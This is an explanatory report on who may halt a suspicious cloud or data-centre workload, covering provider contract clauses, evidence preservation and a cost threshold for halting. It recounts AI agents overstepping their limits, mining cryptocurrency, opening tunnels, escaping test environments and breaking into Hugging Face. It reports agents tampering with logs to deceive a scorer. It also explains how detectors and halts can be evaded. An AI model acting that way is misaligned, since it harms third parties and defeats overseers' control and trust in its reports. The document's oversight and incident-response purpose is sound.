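# Who may halt a suspicious cloud or data-centre workload, and by what procedure

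## Who can switch off a running workload, and what suspension means

A company that wants to train a large AI model or run thousands of AI agents often rents computing from a provider such as AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, or it may place its own servers in a building that another company powers, cools and guards (colocation). Several businesses therefore have some control over any one workload (a computing job on rented or hosted machines), and each can halt a different part of it. Their right to do so is least clear when a monitoring system reports something odd and nobody yet knows the cause.

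*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train ROME, an AI agent for programming work. The servers were probing the internal network, and some of their traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The ROME team first suspected a badly configured outbound filter or a break-in, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The engineers then matched the firewall's timestamps against their own training logs and found that the agent itself was the source. It could run code while it learned by trial and error, and without being prompted to, it had diverted GPUs to mining and opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection through which someone outside can reach a machine that blocks incoming traffic.

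At the first alert, the traffic could have come from a configuration mistake, an intruder, a customer secretly mining cryptocurrency, or an agent acting outside its limits. The firewall had recorded the connections, but the tool calls that caused them were in the team's own logs.

### The layers of control

The customer's administrator has the finest control, and can kill one process or revoke one credential while leaving everything else running. The administrator can also read the code and logs to find out what the job was doing. AWS (2026), in its terms for UK public bodies, leaves buyers to design and secure their own applications and data. But the administrator may be the suspect, or an intruder may have taken over the account.

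The AI developer comes next, if the workload calls a model that the developer serves from its own systems. The developer can block one customer's access or withdraw the model for everyone, and it can see requests and answers for as long as it keeps them (30 days, in the case of Anthropic's Fable 5). In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, as it explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An agent that loses access to one model may still carry on with another. For *ANT* (2026), a dataset of network traffic from coding agents, researchers ran Anthropic's Claude Code software with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2-Pro as well as with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

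A reseller rents capacity from a cloud provider and sells it to its own customers. It can close the accounts it holds for them, but it normally knows what they spend, not what they run. If customers share an account, suspending it stops all their workloads. Under a sample contract clause in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses*, AWS may suspend the reseller's accounts immediately and notifies only the reseller. The reseller then has to tell the customer, who may well have noticed the stopped machines already.

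The cloud provider controls the machines and can lock an account out of its own systems, but it has only partial knowledge of what customers are running. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged that providers could probably recognise large-scale training or inference (running a finished model to answer requests) from billing and hardware data, and could estimate how much computing a job had used. They rated cutting off an account as highly feasible, but judged that a provider could not cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Contracts also limit that access. In its standard customer agreement, AWS (2026) promises not to access customers' content except where it must do so to run the service or comply with the law. A provider that cannot isolate the suspicious workload has to suspend other work along with it, perhaps the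 customer's whole account, including its website and payroll.

A colocation landlord sees even less. It does not own the servers, and the *Privacy Statement* of Equinix, a large data-centre operator, disclaims any access to the information on customers' equipment in its buildings. Landlords do measure electricity. Cologix (2023), another operator, gives customers power reports in amps, kilowatts and kilowatt-hours through its portal. Landlords can also cut the supply, and their contracts deal mostly with physical problems. Under its terms, 11:11 Systems (2024) may limit power or suspend service if a customer draws more than its allowance and does not correct it. A licence agreement between Equinix and US state, local and education customers covers equipment that endangers the site or interferes with others. The customer has no more than an hour to stop the problem, offer an acceptable plan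 or let Equinix step in. After that, Equinix may suspend services, but it must promptly reverse the suspension once it is reasonably satisfied that the interference has ended.

Neither clause concerns what the machines compute. Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), however, allows the company to suspend a customer for hacking, among many other reasons, though the company accepts no obligation to monitor. Other colocation providers may have no such right. The law firm Pillsbury lists rights to suspend access for safety, security or compliance reasons among the points to negotiate in a colocation agreement.

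When a data-centre landlord opens the breaker, everything on that circuit stops abruptly. Switch, a US operator, does not allow customers to install their own battery backup downstream of its power system, so servers there have no backup power for an orderly shutdown. Anything in memory is lost, including evidence of what the job was doing.

Cutting off one company can also take down its customers' servers, and those of their customers in turn. In March 2026 the operator of a London data centre cut power and network to the cages of HostDime, a hosting company, over a contractual dispute. This also took down the servers of customers of VPSDime, a smaller host that was itself a HostDime customer. VPSDime's *More Information on our London, UK Outage* (2026) passed on HostDime's assurance that the data was safe, but nobody could get at the drives. VPSDime then hired a specialist firm to fetch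 the machines, and the firm's staff waited in the reception area for hours, according to VPSDime's *Update on our London UK Outage* (2026).

A network carrier can disconnect the building or a customer's line. When traffic is encrypted, the carrier sees little more than addresses, timing and volume, although datasets such as *ANT* are meant to help auditors learn to infer an agent's behaviour from those traces. Disconnection would have broken ROME's tunnel, but it would not necessarily stop a training run, because the chips in a cluster exchange results inside the building. It would also cut off every other service on the line.

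The electricity supplier can cut power to a whole site, which stops every tenant's workloads once the batteries and generators run out. The supplier sees only the site's total power draw, but this can help distinguish training from inference. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training resembles a steady industrial load when measured over hours, with thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while inference varies with users' requests.

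The difference between training and inference is sharper over seconds. Each training step has a calculation phase that draws more power and a phase that draws less, in which the chips exchange results, so the load rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this cycle as its timing drifts. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at sites that had declared inference, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because a total in kilowatt-hours would not show the cycle. An operator who made the work per step extremely uneven could evade detection in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day.

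For anyone deciding whether to halt a job, the more important limit is that the detector responds to a repeating schedule, so other loads with a similar cycle also trigger it. An alarm is a good reason to ask the customer about the job, but weak grounds for cutting the power.

### Jobs that restart elsewhere

A shutdown further down the chain affects more unrelated users and may still fail to stop the workload. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* explains why. A service that runs in several cloud regions can route its traffic away from one that has gone offline, and software packaged in containers can restart on other machines. Companies pay for these features to keep services running through fires and power cuts, but the features also hinder a shutdown order. An AI agent may also have launched jobs, changed records or passed instructions to other systems before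 someone cuts off its computing. The queued tasks then continue, and any credentials it has passed on still work until somebody revokes them.

Large training runs are easier to locate. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that training a large system required chips in one physical location, so a halt at that site stops the run. The halt does not delete copies of the partly trained model, so the customer can resume training from one wherever it finds enough chips.

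The London outage shows that such a restart is ordinary. While its servers were locked in the building, VPSDime offered to restore service immediately in the Netherlands for customers who had paid for nightly backups. Those customers weren't evading anything, but someone trying to evade a halt could have used the same service. Keeping a workload stopped therefore requires action at more than one layer, usually on the customer's credentials and stored copies as well as on the machines.

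### Suspension and termination

Suspension is a temporary halt to a workload or an account, and the party that imposed it can lift it. Termination ends the contract. AWS's customer agreement treats them quite differently. AWS may suspend access to "any portion or all" of its services immediately upon notice. To terminate without giving a reason it must give at least 30 days' notice. It may terminate at once if the problem that justified a suspension is beyond remedy, or if the customer has not remedied it within 30 days of the suspension, so a suspension can be the first stage of a termination. (These are the terms of June 2026. The suspension clause opens with the same words in a version dated August 14, 2026, an extract of which appears in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.)

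The distinction matters most for the customer's data. After an ordinary termination, AWS leaves the content in place for 30 days and lets a customer who has paid retrieve it, but this promise does not apply when AWS terminates for cause. The clause on the effects of suspension provides only that the customer still owes the fees it incurs and earns no service credits. It does not commit AWS to keeping disks, memory or model weights intact. Anyone who suspends a workload to investigate it, or who may later have to give it back, has to arrange separately to preserve them.

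The legal label is also a poor guide to whether a halt can be reversed in practice. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models was reversed when the Commerce Department cleared their return less than three weeks later (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). A training run that loses power loses the work done since its last saved copy, whatever the interruption is called in the contract.

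### Ability, permission and duty

A company may be able to stop a workload without having the right or the obligation to do so. Suppose a landlord's contract allows suspension only for unpaid bills and dangerous equipment. A tenant has paid and stays within its power limit, but is running something that the landlord's staff find alarming. The landlord can cut the power at the breaker in a second, but it has no contractual right to do so on that ground, and nobody has required it to. Another company might have the contractual right to suspend a workload and still be under no obligation to use it.

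A provider can also have permission to suspend a workload without being able to identify it. AWS's terms allow it to suspend any portion of its services where it reasonably determines that a customer's use poses a security risk. If the risk comes from one of forty models on the same cluster, the clause covers that model, but according to Heim and colleagues, the provider cannot identify it without looking at code or data. The clause also doesn't require suspension, so AWS is free to leave the model running.

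Cross-border supply can leave a company with a duty to stop a workload but little power to do it. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to prevent buyers from getting round American chip restrictions by using machines remotely in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Under a rule of this kind, a company might have to stop supplying computing to a buyer that uses its machines through a middleman. If the company cannot tell the middleman's customers apart, it does not know which job to stop. If it stops them all, and its contract gives it no right to suspend on this ground, the middleman may sue. Whether the rule would excuse the breach depends on the law that governs the contract.

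Sometimes one party has the means, the right and the duty to suspend. For example, an AWS customer that learns one of its own end users has broken the agreement must suspend that user immediately, and normally has both the means and the right to do so.

### Contract, court and government

The right to stop someone else's workload has three main sources. The most common is the provider's contract, in which the customer agrees in advance that the provider may suspend the workload on certain grounds. The provider decides, at least at first, whether those grounds are met. A court can also order a provider or customer to halt a job at the request of someone with a legal claim, and in urgent cases it can do so after hearing only that side. Finally, a government can order a halt itself if a statute gives a minister, department or regulator that power. Officials without that power can still ask for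 a shutdown, and the contract may allow the provider to agree. AWS's contract, for example, lets it terminate immediately "to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities".

How much a provider must know before acting depends on the ground for suspension. Under part of its clause, AWS may act on suspicion if its judgement is reasonable. That part covers use that "could be fraudulent" or could expose someone to liability. Under Equinix's policy, the company may investigate suspected violations and may suspend a user who violates the policy, although some conduct counts as a violation once Equinix reasonably believes it is likely.

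A customer who declares a workload as inference but runs training has not broken the law by that alone, and has breached the contract only if it required an accurate description or barred the training. Normally, only a court or a regulator with the power to make the finding can establish that someone acted illegally, and this tends to happen long after the decision to halt the workload.

On the morning of the firewall alert, the ROME team had only a suspicion. After matching the logs, the engineers knew that their own agent was responsible. That would have been enough to discuss a breach of the provider's terms, but not to show that any person had committed an offence.

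## The first decision after an alert

Whoever receives an alert about a workload has to decide, often within minutes, whether to let it run or to stop something that may be harmless. There are six steps:

1. Confirm that the signal is real and find out what produced it.
2. Identify the account, its owner and the person responsible for the job.
3. Preserve the evidence.
4. Choose the narrowest measure that removes the danger.
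5. Record who decided, when, on what facts and under what authority.
6. Set a time to review the halt, and settle in advance what happens if nobody does.

The order can change when harm is already under way. A responder who sees data leaving a machine should cut its network connection first and copy the disks afterwards. The cut stops the leak and leaves the machine's memory intact.

### How two companies responded in July 2026

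In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives dates for OpenAI's response, often with times to the minute.

On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised the first alert, for suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, and the next day responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the public internet again.

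Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, which reached its production systems between July 11 and July 13. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security signals, exposed the intruder by correlating those signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company could have reacted sooner, because several tools had picked up the activity but the alert never got the severity rating it deserved, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The intruding agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and informed law enforcement. When it disclosed the break-in publicly on July 16, it still did not know whose agents they were.

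OpenAI did not know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19 its monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. In those five and a half hours the agents extended their control over OpenAI's research systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, so OpenAI inferred that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

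OpenAI then widened the halt in stages. On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym from running at all and temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). By July 23 staff had reported that every workload using the main research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the models' weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference involving that model and its derivatives, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

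Both companies ran the systems they acted on, so neither needed a court order or a clause in a customer's contract. At OpenAI, on-call staff let the June run continue and incident responders stopped the July runs, while the response teams reported to executives. The company also briefed its board-level Safety and Security Committee on the new controls (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's later plan includes clarifying who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve their return, which suggests that this was not clear enough in July.

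Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents' behaviour from June 26 to July 13, ending six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs.

### Confirming the alert and finding the owner

The responders on June 27 identified the job behind the alert. But a hacking test is supposed to generate traffic that looks like an attack, so knowing the source may have made the traffic seem harmless. They also needed to check whether the test was staying within the limits its owners had set. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

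How responders label an incident also affects whom they call. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue. The company later understood that, when trying to solve hard tasks, its models had resorted to strategies their developers did not want. A security team can trace an intruder, but it may need the model's developers to say whether an agent is behaving as intended.

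A sudden rise in warnings is evidence too. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* recommends raising an alert's priority automatically when events spike. The security company notes that legitimate software rarely produces hundreds of failed logins in ten minutes across four separate systems.

The account owner may be a victim. The July agents stored files in an account at another company, using a password or key already exposed online, and they worked through a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Suspending either customer for hacking might have hindered the attack, but it would have blamed the wrong party. The responder should ask the owner what the job is meant to do, using a phone number or address already on file, because an intruder may be reading messages sent to the account. If the owner is a suspect, the responder should secure the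 evidence before making contact.

### Preserving the evidence

Responders should first copy whatever will disappear soonest, usually the contents of memory and the list of open connections. They should then copy logs that the system overwrites, followed by disks and saved model weights. An ordinary disk snapshot does not include memory. Contracts may limit a provider's access to customer content, but a provider can often take a snapshot without opening it and settle later who may look at it.

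The copies should be stored where neither the workload nor the customer's account can alter them. Outside investigators of the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face describe a large effort by the agents to tamper with the logs of their own actions to deceive an automated scorer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to mislead human reviewers, but an altered log could still have misled those reviewers.

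According to Hugging Face's account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), its team recovered some of the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion. The logs came from a machine outside the company's network that the agents had used as a base, and the team relied on them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. If someone had wiped that machine first, those logs would have been lost.

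Raw logs are worth keeping even after a first search. According to noze, a simple scan of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets that analysts recovered once they could decode the agents' traffic. Safety filters on commercial AI models also blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. A response team can choose and test such a model before it needs one.

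Preserving model weights requires more care, because a copy of a dangerous model is still dangerous. OpenAI moved the affected versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

### Choosing the narrowest measure

The measures below are listed roughly from lightest to heaviest. In this table, a project is a subdivision of a customer's account that groups the machines and storage for one piece of work.

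| Measure | What it stops | What it destroys | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Slows the job, but harmful actions that need little computing still get through | Nothing stored, though deadlines may slip | Lift the limit |
| Revoking credentials | New access with those keys; running processes and open sessions may continue | Nothing stored, though connected services may fail | Issue new keys and update the programs that used the old ones |
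| Cutting network access | Contact with outside systems, while local computing can continue | Open connections and unfinished transfers | Reconnect, and restart any jobs that failed |
| Pausing with a snapshot | The job itself | Little if the snapshot includes memory, otherwise any work since the last save | Resume from the snapshot |
| Suspending a project | All work in that project | Unsaved work in every job it contains | Reactivate the project and restart its jobs |
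| Suspending an account | Everything the customer runs there, including unrelated services | Unsaved work, and stored data if the provider later deletes it | Reactivate the account and restart each service |
| Cutting power | Every machine on the circuit, including other customers' | Everything in memory, and possibly damaged files | Restore power, check the equipment and restart from saved copies |

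The right measure depends on the danger. Throttling does little against a program that is stealing passwords, because passwords are small. Cutting the network can protect outsiders from an attacking agent, but a training run may continue. If the danger is the model being trained, someone has to pause the run. Responders can also combine measures, for example cutting the network, taking a snapshot and then revoking the credentials.

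A measure can also be too narrow. OpenAI's repair after the July 4 outage closed the routes that responders had found, but the agents could still look for others.

Kaspersky suggests temporary blocks or rate limits as automated first responses. These are easy to undo, so a monitoring system can apply them before a person has confirmed the alert. Suspending an account should normally wait for someone who can check what else the account runs. Narrow measures also need suitable tools, and after the incident OpenAI began developing a way to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task.

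### The threshold for acting

A responder can compare the expected cost of waiting with the expected cost of a mistaken halt. Let p be the chance that the alert is right, H the harm that acting now would avoid, and C the cost of halting a harmless job. Waiting has an expected cost of pH. Halting costs C only if the alert is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Halting is better when

pH > (1 − p)C

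Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + H) > C, and therefore

p > C/(C + H)

As an illustration, suppose acting now would avoid $5 million of harm, a pause would cost $50,000, and shutting down the whole account would cost $2 million. The alert must then have at least about a 1% chance of being right to justify the pause (50,000 / 5,050,000), and about a 29% chance to justify the shutdown (2 / 7). An alert with a 10% chance of being right therefore justifies the pause but not the shutdown.

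The value of p depends on both the quality of the detector and how rare dangerous workloads are. If 100 out of 100,000 workloads are dangerous, a detector that catches 96% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 96 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Each alert then has about a 9% chance of being correct. That is enough to justify the pause in the example, even though most of the paused jobs would be harmless.

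The 29% figure comes from comparing an account-wide shutdown with doing nothing, but the responder could also choose the pause. Suppose the pause would avoid $4 million of the harm and the shutdown all $5 million. The shutdown then avoids an extra $1 million of harm but adds $1.95 million to the cost of a mistake, so it is better than the pause only when p is above about 66%.

A broad halt also does some of its damage when the alert is right, because the customer's payroll stops either way. If the halt causes the full $2 million loss in both cases, it is worthwhile only when the expected harm it prevents (pH) exceeds that loss (C). The alert must then be more than 40% likely to be right, even when the alternative is doing nothing.

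When a large laboratory halts or restricts a workload, it can put the freed chips to other uses. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking ability, and in the following week the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, according to OpenAI. But a customer who rents a cluster for one training run may have nothing else to run on it, and a customer whose account is suspended cannot run anything.

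### Where the rule falls short

Even if the calculation shows that a halt is worth its cost, the person ordering it needs legal authority. The customer may have a right to continued service, or to notice before a suspension. A provider whose contract caps damages will set C too low if it counts only what it might have to pay, because the customer's actual losses may be far larger.

The person who decides whether to halt a workload may also not be the one harmed if it continues. Stopping the hacking tests in June would have delayed OpenAI's research, but letting them run harmed Hugging Face. The rule therefore gives a sensible answer only if H includes harm to third parties.

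Some harms, such as deaths or the irreversible theft of model weights, have no credible price. If a responder sets H at $10 billion, even the $2 million shutdown becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.02%, and almost any alert would justify closing an account. An interrupted hospital service is just as hard to price. An organisation can instead agree in advance which events require an immediate pause and which services stay on unless a named person approves the halt.

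Often nobody knows p, especially when the behaviour is new, but a rough range may be enough. If p is between 2% and 20%, the $50,000 pause is justified and the $2 million shutdown is not, whatever the exact value, so a better estimate would not change the choice. If the range crosses the threshold, a cheap, easily reversed pause gives the team time to find out more.

OpenAI's monitors now examine models' written reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

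### Recording the decision and reviewing it

The person who orders a halt should write down the time, the facts known at that point, the other measures considered and the source of their authority. If the customer later seeks compensation, the record will show what the decision-maker knew before the investigation finished. In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, one security executive complained that nobody had defined who would decide on a shutdown under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, how fast, or what would follow a false alarm. A provider can answer those questions for its own staff in a written procedure.

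The review time matters because a halt usually becomes more expensive the longer it lasts. If the $50,000 pause lasts four hours, a two-day pause at the same rate would cost $600,000 and raise the threshold for halting to about 11%, so the evidence that justified the shorter pause may not be enough.

OpenAI stopped another run on September 20, after a model under test contacted a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. A monitor raised the alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The new monitoring was much faster than in July, but the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Kaspersky recommends drills for security teams, and these should include testing the shutdown.

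OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company would bring them back only after confirming the repair and doing further adversarial testing. Those conditions guard against another early restart like the one on July 7, but they have no deadline. A suspended customer also needs a set date for checking whether the conditions have been met, or a temporary halt can become a termination.

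## Suspension under the cloud provider's contract

A cloud provider usually suspends a customer under standard terms that the customer accepted with a click. The provider needs nobody's permission, so it can act within minutes of an alert.

### The AWS agreement

Section 4.1 of AWS's Customer Agreement, in the version of June 1, 2026, lists four groups of reasons for suspending a customer or one of the customer's own users:

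- Their use of the services poses a security risk to the services or to any third party, could harm AWS's systems or another customer's, could expose AWS or anyone else to liability, or could be fraudulent.
- The customer or one of its users is in material breach of the agreement.
- The customer has not paid.
- The customer has stopped operating normally or is insolvent.

The first group of grounds matters most for a suspicious workload because it covers what could happen, so AWS does not have to show that anyone has done harm. The second group requires an actual, material breach. If the ROME agent had been running on AWS, the first, unexplained alert about it would probably have supported a suspension under the first group, but probably not under the second.

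For all four groups, AWS must "reasonably determine" that the ground applies. The agreement does not define the phrase, but its ordinary meaning is that a sensible provider could have reached that conclusion from what it knew at the time. A suspension can therefore be proper even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The word "reasonably" gives customers some protection. To suspend an account under its terms for US federal agencies that bought through a reseller, AWS (2012) only had to determine that someone had broken the acceptable use policy. Under that wording, a customer would find it harder to challenge an honest decision made on thin evidence.

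The current clause does not require AWS to have a person look at the alert or ask the customer about it, or to choose the narrowest measure. A customer could argue that closing a whole account over one odd process was unreasonable, but "reasonably" applies to AWS's view of the facts, and once AWS holds that view, the clause allows it to suspend any or all of the services. Blaming an intruder will not help much either, because under section 2.1 customers are responsible for everything that happens in their accounts, authorised or not, unless AWS's own breach caused it.

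AWS must give notice of a suspension, but it can do so at the moment the suspension begins. An email counts as received when AWS sends it, whether or not it arrives, and AWS may post the notice on its website instead. A company whose email runs on the suspended account could miss the message, so it should host its address for notices elsewhere.

The customer owes the fees it incurs during a suspension, but section 3.1 lets AWS choose not to bill for that period unless it reinstates the account. A customer whose account is reinstated may therefore receive a bill that it would not otherwise have received.

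The suspension clause does not oblige AWS to restore service once the problem is fixed. The nearest protection is that a customer has 30 days to fix a problem, if it can be fixed, before AWS may terminate the contract.

AWS can terminate a customer's contract at a government's request, but it promises to disclose the customer's content to a government only if the law or a binding order requires it. AWS's usual promise to leave content in place for 30 days does not apply to such a termination. The suspension clause does not mention government requests, so AWS would need another ground for a temporary halt, such as possible liability.

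### Two business days for prohibited content

The Service Terms, a separate document that AWS (2026) last updated on May 11, set out a gentler procedure. It applies when AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law, infringes someone's rights or violates a material term of the agreement. AWS notifies the customer and may ask it to remove the content or block access to it. If the customer has not done so within two business days, AWS may remove or block the content itself, and it may suspend services only to the extent that it cannot do so.

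A customer that receives such a notice on a Friday evening has until Tuesday evening. That would be too long to wait when an agent is breaking into other companies' systems. But AWS can skip the wait if the content is illegal, if it may disrupt or threaten the services, or if the law or a government order or request calls for removal. It must notify the customer promptly afterwards, unless the law forbids it.

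A customer that AWS suspended without warning might argue that it should have had the two days. AWS defines content to include software and data, which would cover an agent's code and a model's weights, and the Service Terms prevail where they conflict with the Customer Agreement. AWS could reply that there is no conflict, because the suspension clause concerns how a customer uses the services and the two-day clause concerns what it stores on them. That reply is convincing if an agent is scanning other networks, but weaker if AWS objects only to stored weights that nobody is running.

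The Service Terms also require customers to supply information about their content when AWS reasonably asks for it to check compliance. If AWS cannot see inside a job, it can therefore demand an explanation from the customer instead of suspending the job, and a refusal would itself be a breach.

### How other providers' clauses differ

Google Cloud's terms make a warning the normal first step. If Google becomes aware that a customer is violating its acceptable use policy, it asks the customer to correct the violation and may suspend after 24 hours. A second clause allows immediate suspension in four situations:

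- Google reasonably believes it must act to protect its services, its infrastructure, or other customers and their users.
- Google suspects that an outsider has gained access.
- Google reasonably believes the law requires an immediate suspension.
- The customer has breached the service-specific terms or a list of restrictions.

One of those restrictions forbids any use that violates the acceptable use policy. The same violation therefore falls under both clauses, and the clause that requires no warning applies notwithstanding the one that requires 24 hours' warning. Under a literal reading, Google never has to wait the 24 hours. A court might resist that reading because it would leave the 24-hour clause without effect, but a customer cannot count on having a day to respond.

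These clauses come from the text of July 2025, and Google has changed the terms several times since. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a machine-generated summary of the version dated October 12, 2026, still lists the 24-hour rule. ConductAtlas (2026) also compared the texts before and after September 2 and found that Google had gained the right to terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach cannot be cured.

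AWS can suspend service over a risk to any third party, while the equivalent ground in Google's terms protects only Google and its customers. If an agent on Google Cloud attacked a hospital that did not use Google Cloud, Google would need another ground, such as its ban on illegal activity. That would require an actual breach, whereas AWS could suspend service because of the risk alone.

Google's terms allow it to review a customer's applications, data and projects when investigating a potential violation. AWS (2021) may also investigate any suspected violation of its acceptable use policy, but its promise about customers' content limits what it can open. Google may therefore be able to identify the job that caused an alert when AWS cannot.

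In 2025, Microsoft's Product Terms, which govern Azure, limited the scope of a suspension more tightly. If a customer violated the acceptable use policy, Microsoft would suspend a service only to the extent reasonably necessary, and would give reasonable notice unless it believed it had to act immediately.

The table sets the AWS and Google clauses beside the Equinix colocation licence for US state, local and education customers.

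| Clause | What triggers it | Time to fix the problem | What the provider may stop | When it must restore service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, temporary suspension | Reasonable determination of a risk, breach, non-payment or insolvency | None before suspension | Any or all services | No express duty |
| AWS, prohibited content | Reasonable belief that content is unlawful or breaks the terms | Two business days, with exceptions | The content first, then services if necessary | No express duty |
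| Google, policy violation | Awareness of a violation | 24 hours | All or part of the customer's use | Once the customer corrects the violation |
| Google, immediate suspension | Need to protect Google or its customers, suspected intrusion, legal requirement or breach | None | All or part of the customer's use | Once the cause is resolved |
| Equinix, colocation | Equipment that endangers the site or interferes with others | One hour at most | Services to the customer | Promptly, once satisfied that the interference has ended |

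### Whether the terms name dangerous AI

AWS's acceptable use policy, dated July 2021, does not mention AI, but it forbids customers to violate the security of any network or computer, which would cover an agent that hacks. The policy that Google Cloud (2026) adopted in February, and has since replaced, did not mention AI either. AWS has a separate Responsible AI Policy, but it applies to AI services that AWS itself provides. A customer training its own model on plain rented GPUs would not be using one of those services.

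Google has gone a little further. Since October 2026 its restrictions have expressly covered AI agents as well as its services, according to ConductAtlas. Customers may not use agents for high-risk activities, unapproved cryptocurrency mining or breaches of export controls, among other things. This extends an existing list of forbidden uses to a new tool. The list does not mention agents that have escaped their owners' control, or the training of models with dangerous abilities.

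A provider therefore has to treat a dangerous AI workload as something more familiar, such as hacking or fraud. This works well enough for agents. Had ROME run on AWS, its mining would have broken a flat ban on mining cryptocurrency, even though nobody told the agent to do it. It works badly for training, because a model that could later help people break into power stations harms nobody's systems while it is still being trained, and the customer may have declared the job honestly and paid for it. AWS could argue that the run poses a security risk to third parties. Google's protective ground would be harder to apply. A provider that wants clear authority over such runs needs to write it into the contract before an alert arrives.

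### From automated flag to suspension

Google has published more than most providers about how it handles abuse. Its *Policy violations FAQ* says that algorithms scan for projects that look malicious. The algorithms compare a project's resource use with that of most legitimate customers, and also consider the customer's history and the typical behaviour of malicious projects. An unusual but lawful workload, such as a first large training run from a new customer, could look suspicious on all three measures. Google's guide to Google Cloud abuse notifications lists leaked credentials, cryptocurrency mining, malware and phishing as examples of what prompts a warning. The examples do not include an agent acting outside its limits, although such an agent might cause several of them.

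Google emails the project's owner to describe the problem and how to fix it. If the owner does not respond in time, Google may suspend the project, and in a security emergency it may do so without warning. The owner can appeal, and a member of staff reviews the appeal within two business days. The FAQ mentions a human reviewer only at this stage, so a person may not have examined the evidence before the suspension.

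A suspension can stop much more than the workload that caused it. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* describe several levels. Suspending a project stops all its workloads, and suspending a billing account stops every project attached to it. If Google disables a person's entire Google account, including Gmail and Photos, any cloud project with no other active owner also stops. Sharma's *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026) reports that Google locked a developer out of such an account in November 2026, then said its anti-hijacking systems had made a mistake. An error in a system built to protect consumers' email could therefore halt a business's servers if the locked-out person is their only active owner. The guidelines recommend adding a second owner.

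Suspension does not preserve evidence for long. Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and fully deletes it about 30 days later, although it deletes some stored files much sooner. An investigator who needs the disks should copy them well before then.

Google introduced more human review after a customer complained in 2018. 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support* reports that the anonymous customer used Google Cloud to monitor hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants in eight countries. Google's systems detected "potential suspicious activity" and turned everything off without warning. The customer had three business days to resolve the problem or Google would delete the project, and worried about what would have happened if the cardholder had been on leave.

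On July 18, 2018, Google announced in *Improving our account management policies to better support customers* that it would stop automatically suspending established customers who paid offline when it suspected fraud, and would delay suspensions for established customers who paid online. Other customers would get a second human review before a suspension. According to 9to5Google, Google also changed who could suspend an account and retrained the teams that reviewed flagged accounts. These measures give established customers the most protection. That makes sense for fraud, since thieves tend to open new accounts, but an established customer can still lose control of an agent.

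### When a reseller stands in between

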